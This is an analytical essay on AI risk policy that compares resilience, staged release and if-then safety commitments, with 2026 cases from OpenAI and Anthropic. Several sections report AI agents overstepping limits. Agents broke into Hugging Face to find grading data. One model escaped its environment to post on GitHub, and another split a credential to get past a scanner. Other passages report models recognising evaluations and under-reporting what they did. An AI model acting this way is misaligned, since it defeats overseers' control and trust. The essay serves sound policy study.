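Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be "downstream" of the model, where an attack would do its damage, because a request often contains too little information to show whether it is harmful. A criminal who wants an employee's password might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then write a friendly email, but a marketing department might ask for the same things. Only the criminal's software contains the whole plan, so training the model to refuse would either block honest users or miss the attack. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

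To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and governments to track access to dangerous materials. They also propose paying trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps in these controls. To guard against cyberattacks, they want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies use AI to find their own weaknesses, and to reward outside experts who report flaws.

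These defences depend on knowing what is going wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. They recommend that governments require companies to report harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and independent researchers, set up early warning systems, and hire more people with technical expertise. Without such staff, an agency could receive a thousand incident reports and not notice that 50 of them had the same cause.

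They expect these measures to help whatever AI turns out to be like. They also recommend some that might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as encouraging competition through open-weight models and spreading authority among several regulators. For these, they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can merge its regulators again if the arrangement fails, but nobody can take back a published model, so the government could only stop the next release. Popper's method would therefore support several regulators more clearly than it supports open weights, even though both count as resilience measures.

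### How restriction could raise the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for building it or bans on open-weight models. They think these policies could make society less safe.

Restrictions can deprive defenders of tools they need. Someone who wants to fix the flaws in a hospital's software needs much the same tool as someone who wants to exploit them. If the law or the model's training prevents everyone from using that tool, determined attackers may train their own while hospitals go without. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier generation of automated tools that found far more software flaws than humans could. These tools were free to everyone and became a standard part of defence, in part because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

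Restrictions can also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a single flaw affects many users at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study the most capable models. People might also neglect other defences while relying on restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to relying on a dam, which does more damage if it breaks when nobody downstream has prepared.

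They doubt that limits on the spread of advanced AI would last long. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, they argue, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. To preserve that gap, a government would have to restrict more and more of what people may publish. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it, but it later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

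Much of this is persuasive against a government that relies on restriction alone, but less so against one that also builds resilience. The cost of a restriction falls mainly on AI companies and their customers, whereas hospital security needs public money, so spending on one does not automatically reduce spending on the other. The two may still compete for political attention, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. Restricting a few companies takes one decision by a president, while resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has so far mostly failed to provide. This explains why resilience is neglected, but it is also a reason not to rely on it, because a plan that depends on defences will fail if the government is too disorganised to build them.

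### Keeping the first errors small

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse took a middle position in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how the United States had dealt with hazards including toxic chemicals and nuclear reactors. They agreed that people learn about technology mainly by trial and error. But they were studying hazards where the first serious error might be intolerable, so they could not share Popper's assumption that mistakes would be small. They recommended starting with precautions to limit damage, deliberately testing the feared risks, and relaxing or tightening the precautions as evidence came in.

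One of their cases was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments because they feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. Scientists who met at Asilomar in California the next year agreed that most of the work could resume under containment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned a few kinds of experiments and allowed others in laboratories whose security matched the apparent danger. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

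Researchers then tested whether the fear was justified. In one series of experiments, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. As similar results accumulated, the NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1978 into the early 1980s.

Scientists lost a few years on some experiments because of a fear that was mostly unjustified, but if it had been justified, the containment would probably have kept an early accident small. The case does not show how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger, because they were never tested against one. The NIH also had advantages that AI regulators lack. It paid for much of the research, the work took place in a limited number of laboratories, and a weakened bacterium was a cheap safeguard that hardly reduced what scientists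 could learn.

### Survivors and lead time

All these writers assume that someone will be left who can learn from an error and act on it, which may not be true after a sudden catastrophe or a lasting concentration of power. Resilience also requires some parts of society to remain undamaged so that they can help the rest recover. A town whose hospital fails can send patients to the next town, unless both hospitals rely on the same AI system and it fails in both. Having many competing suppliers, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, would reduce the risk of such shared failures, though less so if the suppliers all trained their models in similar ways.

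Defences also take time to build. The slow spread of AI through the economy gives society time to learn about accidents and lost jobs, but it gives much less protection against deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a new technology. A hospital may need a year of meetings, purchases and training before it uses a new AI tool, while a criminal can start using it the day it becomes available.

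Suppose a company builds a model in January that can find a dangerous flaw in hospital software, a free equivalent appears in May, and hospitals need nine months to replace the software. If they start in January, they finish at the end of September, and attackers have five months to exploit the flaw. A restriction that held back the free model until August would reduce this to two months. But if the hospitals start only when attackers get the model, they are exposed for nine months either way. A delay of a few months can therefore be valuable if someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede something similar when they say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

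Defenders must also notice an attack. In autumn 2026 India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, announced that several AI developers had told it that their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, an October opinion piece in The New Indian Express, points out that none of the organisations appears to have noticed. The developers found every case by reviewing their own records. The models had used exposed passwords and settings, so ordinary downstream security could have kept them out. CERT-In did detect a separate criminal campaign that used AI tools. It reported that the tools had cut the time between a break-in and its final damage from days to a few hours, so a defence that depends on people has to detect and respond to an attack within those hours.

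Other critics doubt that the gradual change will last. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. It says Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because slowing down its own defences would be too dangerous for a country facing such an unusual technology. Thompson raises the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves, which cars never did. If so, little of what a government learned from one generation of AI might apply to the next.

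### How the view changed in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information about how OpenAI was grading them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a recovery much like the ones advocates of resilience hope for. The company cancelled the affected passwords and access keys, tightened the controls on its computing clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious warnings would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

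The incident was harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI's risks came mainly from deployment, so that the speed of progress inside laboratories mattered little. These agents did their damage during a test. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledged underestimating how unevenly AI abilities advance, and therefore how soon AI might become good at cyberattacks. They now think it plausible that AI will shift the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, and they call for urgent action.

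Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their general approach. They reject the assumption that an AI agent acting outside its instructions is inherently catastrophic, and want governments to identify particular dangers and build defences against each. They would make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how companies organise their safety work. They also want more research into AI control, meaning methods of monitoring and confining agents that do not depend on the agents having good intentions. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but will not be enough for more capable agents. Confining an agent before anyone knows how dangerous it is resembles the containment of modified bacteria in the 1970s, and brings their position closer to Morone and Woodhouse's.

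Kapoor and Narayanan answer people who fear a sudden catastrophe with what they call the continuity hypothesis, that warning signs will appear while the harm is still small. They think the events of 2026 support it. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, the damage was limited, and the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence that early warnings can occur and that people notice them. But investigators can count only the incidents that someone has found, and those will over-represent agents that are bad at hiding what they did. The Indian cases, which came to light because the developers checked their own records, suggest that the number of undetected incidents may not be small.

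In the July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also says he considers the whole framework correct unless the trend breaks, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously. In 2025, he and Kapoor had proposed tracking how fast people adopt new AI applications, as a sign of whether regulators still had time to act. Adoption speed would have given no warning of the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents involved were still in testing.

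## The case for releasing AI in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough for people to find its faults. Developers can also control the pace by letting a few people use a new model before offering it to everyone. OpenAI, which has defended this practice at greatest length, calls it "iterative deployment".

### The developers' argument

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing a series of gradually more powerful systems, observing the effects of each and correcting it before releasing the next. It saw little use in planning "in a vacuum" because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Gradual release would give people and institutions time to adjust, and governments time to write rules, while the stakes were fairly low. Above all, OpenAI wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right".

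Suppose a flaw harms one user in 1,000. A company that starts with 10,000 users will harm about ten of them before it learns of the flaw, while one that starts with 100 million will harm about 100,000. But the smaller release helps only if the company finds the flaw before it expands access. If the harm takes six months to appear and the company opens the model to everyone after two weeks, starting small will have prevented almost none of the harm.

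OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* added an argument based on how AI develops. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, which would make experience with weak systems little more than practice. It now expected a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so developers could study the current system to learn how to make the next one safe. Those lessons carry over only to the extent that successive models resemble one another, and OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

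OpenAI does not defend general release in every case. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms might shift, and that it would then change its plans significantly. The 2025 statement lists alternatives, including restricting a model to trusted users and releasing only the model's outputs. A company with a dangerous biology model, for example, could publish the design of a new drug and keep the model to itself.

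### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019. The model, GPT-2, continued any text a user gave it, and OpenAI trained it in four sizes. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to The Decoder, OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale.

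*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned in these nine months. Staff watched online forums for plans to misuse the model and found some talk of spam and phishing, but no strong evidence of actual misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideology, and OpenAI's best detector missed about one in 20 of the full model's texts.

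Staff who watch forums are likely to see amateurs but not intelligence services or professional criminals, who rarely discuss their plans in public. GPT-2 was also of limited use. It tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, could not reliably follow instructions, and took some technical skill to run, so a propagandist might have gotten better results by hiring a writer. The quiet nine months therefore provided little evidence about later models that could hold a conversation or write working software. Bengio and colleagues now count AI-generated media among the AI harms with robust evidence.

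OpenAI's 2025 statement treated the gradual release of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history and argued that the release had itself been iterative deployment (Fortune, 2025). The dates support him, since OpenAI released something at every step and used what it learned to decide on the next. The lack of misuse does not show that the caution was excessive. The delay kept researchers from the larger models for only a few months, and nobody could have known beforehand that the feared misuse would not occur.

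### What each stage can reveal

Employees are usually the first people to use a new model for real work. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work unattended for very long periods, and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed. Older models generally gave up when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one internal exercise, staff told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but under the rules of the public benchmark being used, entrants were to post on GitHub, a website for sharing software. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its closed computing environment and then posted on GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using a login credential, so it broke the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together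 later.

OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because each step could look harmless alone. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. This is good evidence for starting small, since a few users exposed problems the tests had missed. But a developer's employees are mostly skilled and honest, so their experience is a poor guide to what criminals or schoolchildren will do with a model.

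Before release, outside specialists can search for some of those uses by trying to trick a model into helping with an attack. In a few weeks, they may find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. They have more trouble learning how the model behaves when nobody seems to be testing it. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, was remarkably good at recognising evaluations, which raised the concern that it was behaving well only to pass them.

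In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported that, surprisingly, models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in tests also tended to do better in use. Tests may therefore be a better guide to which of two models is safer than to how often either will misbehave.

A limited release lets customers try a model on their own work. In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* notes that everyone in that wider group got the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, on the same day. Trials like this can show whether a tool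 is useful and how often its safeguards interrupt legitimate work. They are a poor guide to misuse because the company chose these customers for being unlikely to misuse the tool.

Some failures are too rare to find without general release. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Now suppose that a model fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000. If p is the chance of failure per task, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tasks is

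1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which for 54,000 tasks is about 42%, even if the monitors recognise every failure. If the public then gives the model 10 million tasks a day, there will be about 100 such failures daily. General release can also reveal effects on a whole society, such as changes in how pupils learn to reason. By that time, however, the company is no longer running a small trial, and people who never chose to use the model may be among those harmed.

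### What changed the decisions of 2026

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, including Apple, because the model could exploit software vulnerabilities as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). Wide access would have been easier to justify if the model could only find vulnerabilities, although attackers could still have used its findings. The restriction gave the selected companies time to repair their own software before others had the same tool.

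OpenAI changed its plans for Astra as test results came in. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

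OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that followed. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected some of these flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level.

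OpenAI released Astra two days later but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow. This was a weaker barrier than withholding the model, because ordinary customers used the same underlying model. Its training and several layers of filters were supposed to keep them from using the restricted abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model may stop many of the rest, but a customer who got past them would gain abilities meant for more trusted users.

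Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, attributes the following account to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes by using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when the model meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but did not meet the company's safety standard.

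OpenAI kept the base model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

OpenAI based its decisions about both Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra on its own tests, before any customer had used either model. These cases support the early stages of a staged release, but they are weaker support for the view that developers learn most by releasing AI.

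### Regulatory sandboxes

Governments have their own version of a staged release, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The company and the regulator first agree on what the company will test, on whom, for how long and with what safeguards. The regulator advises the company on the law, monitors the trial and can stop it. For example, a hospital software company might test a tool for ranking emergency patients at two hospitals, with a nurse checking every ranking, before offering it to a hundred hospitals.

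Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one national AI sandbox, which it may set up jointly with other states. Amendments in 2026 moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. National authorities must help participants identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a serious risk emerges and nobody can reduce it effectively, the authority can suspend or end the trial. Companies remain liable for damage they cause to others, but they do not face fines under the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. At the end, the authority writes a report on the results, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the law.

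The best-studied sandbox is the one Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened for financial firms in 2016. In its 2017 lessons-learned report, the FCA wrote that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% had received investment during or after the trial. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox.

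These are business results. The FCA also described safeguards for customers, such as requiring firms that moved money through digital currencies to refund any that went missing, but it did not estimate how much harm the sandbox had prevented. An estimate would require comparing losses or complaints among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside it. A high launch rate is hard to interpret without this comparison. The trials may have fixed the products' faults, or the FCA, which accepted only about a third of applicants for the first two groups, may have admitted firms whose products had few faults.

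The EU may eventually have better evidence, because it requires its national authorities to publish annual reports that cover incidents as well as good practice. Sandboxes suit products with a definite use, such as the hospital tool, because the regulator can tell what success and failure look like. A plan for a general model is harder to write, because millions of people will use the model for purposes that neither the company nor the regulator has thought of. Formal modeling also suggests that a sandbox's value depends on whether the harm shows up during the trial.

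### Danger before release

The early stages of a release can be risky, even though they are meant to be where mistakes do the least damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. Internal use can be riskier than testing. According to a summary of OpenAI's safety policy in ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees may let a model use much of the internet and the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure. The first users may therefore give a model some of its widest access when they have the least experience with it.

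Mistakes at this stage can also be impossible to undo. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its long-running model had made against instructions, but other people had already seen the method it described, a better way to train small models. OpenAI lists six later record-breaking entries that cite the post, including one by a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7. Sharing this method did no harm, but a working attack on software could have spread just as easily.

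OpenAI has mainly responded by adding checks before internal use begins. A model now has to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before staff can use it, and monitors review its actions and written reasoning. OpenAI has also cut off its frontier training environments from the live internet and built a system that, according to ITHome, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. In the safety overview that announced some of these measures, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so one of the main sources the monitors rely on was becoming less reliable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should be required to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for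 successful actions.

In November OpenAI also brought in assessors from four outside organisations to examine its models during training and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they lacked the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Assessors from one group, Apollo Research, can publish unfavourable findings. But they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

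### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot go back a stage. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that Altman gave this as his reason for delaying an open-weight model in July 2025. The same was true of GPT-2. If people had misused the August release, OpenAI could have cancelled the November one, but it could not have taken back the August model.

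Before OpenAI published the model's weights in August 2025, it imitated the worst users by retraining copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It judged that even these copies stayed below its threshold for high risk. Such testing is a sensible precaution because publishing the weights cannot be reversed. But it covers only the methods OpenAI knew at the time, and people who downloaded the model can keep trying new ones indefinitely.

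Open-weight models can also undermine restrictions on other models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI can reply that it gives defenders access before the public and does some of the defensive work itself. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated highly severe, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes.

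### Competition

Each stage delays revenue and gives rivals time to catch up. When OpenAI launched Astra, it first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to discover a simple way round the safeguards or a fault that interrupts people's work, but not a fraud that takes a month to organise. OpenAI's list of releases shows four more launches of GPT-6 models or versions between 22 September and 26 October. If a harm takes two months to appear, many users will have changed models by then, and investigators may struggle to work out which model caused it.

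Critics have long doubted that an AI company would slow down when it mattered. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's 2023 promises to an oil company's pledge to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence against this. It delayed Astra, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to secure its research, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model. Cancelling was easier because OpenAI had another product ready, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched the next day and advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price.

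OpenAI accepts that it can't solve this problem alone. It has called for an international organisation that would enable coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when safety work and society's defences need time to catch up. Until such an organisation exists, a developer that lengthens its stages must hope that its competitors will do the same or that its customers will wait.

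## The case for commitments triggered by warning signs

A developer that releases AI in stages must still decide at each stage whether the results are bad enough to stop, and it may have to decide in the same week that a rival launches a model. Under an if-then commitment, the developer makes this decision in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model's release, or even its development, until they are.

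### Agreeing without a shared forecast

Suppose one official expects that within a year AI will be able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and another thinks this is decades away. They will probably disagree about restricting today's models, but they can both accept a rule that nobody should offer a model with this ability to the public without strong safeguards. The first official expects the rule to matter soon, while the second expects it to require little more than regular testing. They don't have to agree on dates, which forecasters have predicted badly, but they do have to agree on which abilities would be dangerous.

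Karnofsky notes that few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and few of those who do want to use one. An AI model that could replace an expert adviser would give many more people the means to make one. He suggests a capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire", based on how much a model could help someone who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would cross the threshold if its advice gave this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

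The ideal test of whether a model helps amateurs make and release biological weapons would give basic equipment to two groups, give only one of them the model, and compare how many people in each succeeded. Nobody can run this test, because successful participants would have released real weapons. Researchers could instead use a harmless microbe that is about as hard to work with. They could also have a human expert stand in for the AI, record what the amateurs ask, and later check whether a model answers as well as the expert did. Most developers use cheaper tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that does well might still fail to help an amateur in a laboratory.

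Under Karnofsky's commitment, a company whose model crosses the threshold may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. A "red team" of specialists, perhaps from outside the company, can test this by trying to get the advice from the model. The company must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A company that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice means pausing development when tests show that the threshold is near.

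Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop such an attack outside the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Karnofsky accepts that controls on materials might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice, but he still thinks it prudent to prepare in case a dangerous model arrives before those controls are in place.

Karnofsky does not recommend if-then commitments for every risk. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to specify in advance, and he thinks people may handle them better by reacting as they notice them. For example, if reliance on AI gradually weakens pupils' reasoning, the damage depends on how schools use the technology, and there may be no level of AI ability at which it begins. In December, he published a follow-up paper on capabilities that could serve as thresholds (Karnofsky, 2024).

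### How early the trigger must sit

Models keep improving between tests and while developers build safeguards, so a commitment has to take effect some margin before a model becomes dangerous. Karnofsky calls this margin a "buffer".

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an ability doubles every four months, the developer tests for it every three months, and the safeguards take two months to build. In the worst case, the model passes the trigger just after a test. The developer discovers this three months later and finishes the safeguards two months after that. During those five months the ability grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, so the trigger has to be set at 1/2.4, or about 42%, of the dangerous level.

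In general, if the ability doubles every d months, tests are t months apart and safeguards take s months, the trigger must be no higher than

2^(−(t + s)/d)

of the dangerous level. The result is sensitive to all three numbers:

| Illustrative case | Months of growth | Growth | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 5 | 2.4 times | 42% |
| Tests every month | 3 | 1.7 times | 59% |
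| Doubling every eight months | 5 | 1.5 times | 65% |
| Safeguards take a year | 15 | 13.5 times | 7% |

A trigger at 7% would catch models that are far from dangerous, so a developer whose safeguards take a year to build has to start before any test shows they are needed. Karnofsky thinks commitments can help, because a company that knows which safeguards it will need can hire people and set a schedule. Anthropic, for example, reported that its security and other safety teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

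A promise to halt also allows a later trigger. If the developer in the original example stopped improving the model as soon as it failed a test, the ability would grow for only three months, and the trigger could be set at 59%. A developer that intends to keep training while it builds safeguards needs the earlier trigger.

The calculation assumes that tests measure an ability accurately and that the ability grows smoothly. If a test revealed only 70% of a model's ability, the trigger would have to be set at a measured score of about 29% of the dangerous level instead of 42%. Some abilities also appear suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that one of them, learning from examples in a prompt, emerged fully within a fivefold increase in computing power, and concludes that a model's dangers could change within a threefold increase or less. That conclusion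 favoured OpenAI's original plan to test after every doubling of effective computing power over Anthropic's plan to test after every fourfold increase.

### What became of the promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, with stricter safeguards at each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

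OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published later that year, rated the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if this risk was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024, but planned to choose safeguards case by case.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By August 2025, four more companies had joined and twelve had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate", so a company could keep its promise by setting high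 thresholds.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a lot about the policy's shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

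How much a pause helps depends on how far behind competitors are. Suppose a company needs six months to build a safeguard and its nearest rival is two months behind. If only the company pauses, its less careful rival will have an unprotected model in two months anyway. If the rival were a year behind, the same pause would prevent any unprotected model from appearing while the safeguard was being built. Karnofsky anticipated this problem in 2024 and suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain an "escape clause" for a company whose less careful rival was close to building a more capable model.

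*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues that outsiders had misread the earlier versions as "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that the company broke an unconditional promise, but it also means that the earlier promise protected the public less than many people thought.

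Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The main objection to the new policy is that it no longer obliges a company to pause when rivals are close, which is when the company is most tempted to cut corners. If two companies are a month apart and both have such an exception, neither has to stop, even if each would stop if the other did. Anthropic could reply that a unilateral promise would not solve this problem either, because its rival would still have no obligation to stop.

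Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, as the changelog of version 3.4 shows. Frequent revision is reasonable when researchers are still learning how to test models, but it makes a commitment less useful to anyone relying on it.

Companies can also reinterpret a warning sign once it appears. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that companies should now act as though they had made that promise, because models have since done this or come close. But a trigger that vague could have halted all development because a chatbot lied in a laboratory test. The example is therefore some evidence that people in 2020 would have chosen poor triggers. It is also a reason to define triggers precisely, because a company can nearly always find fault with a vague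 one.

### When OpenAI reached its highest threshold

OpenAI kept its capability thresholds, and GPT-6 Astra became the first model it placed at the highest one, "Critical", in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below, "High", about seven months earlier.

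On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Previously it had required monitoring only during training and tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

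Before releasing Astra in September, OpenAI decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The threshold affected what OpenAI did, even though the changes were a considerable burden. The size of the threshold's effect is hard to judge because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which had already led it to pause some training. The trigger also came late. When OpenAI imposed its strictest rules, it already had a model that might have been past the threshold, and on 18 August it still had not moved a significant share of its work with Astra into environments that met those rules. A buffer would have required those environments to be ready while the company's best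 model was clearly below the Critical level.

### Safety cases

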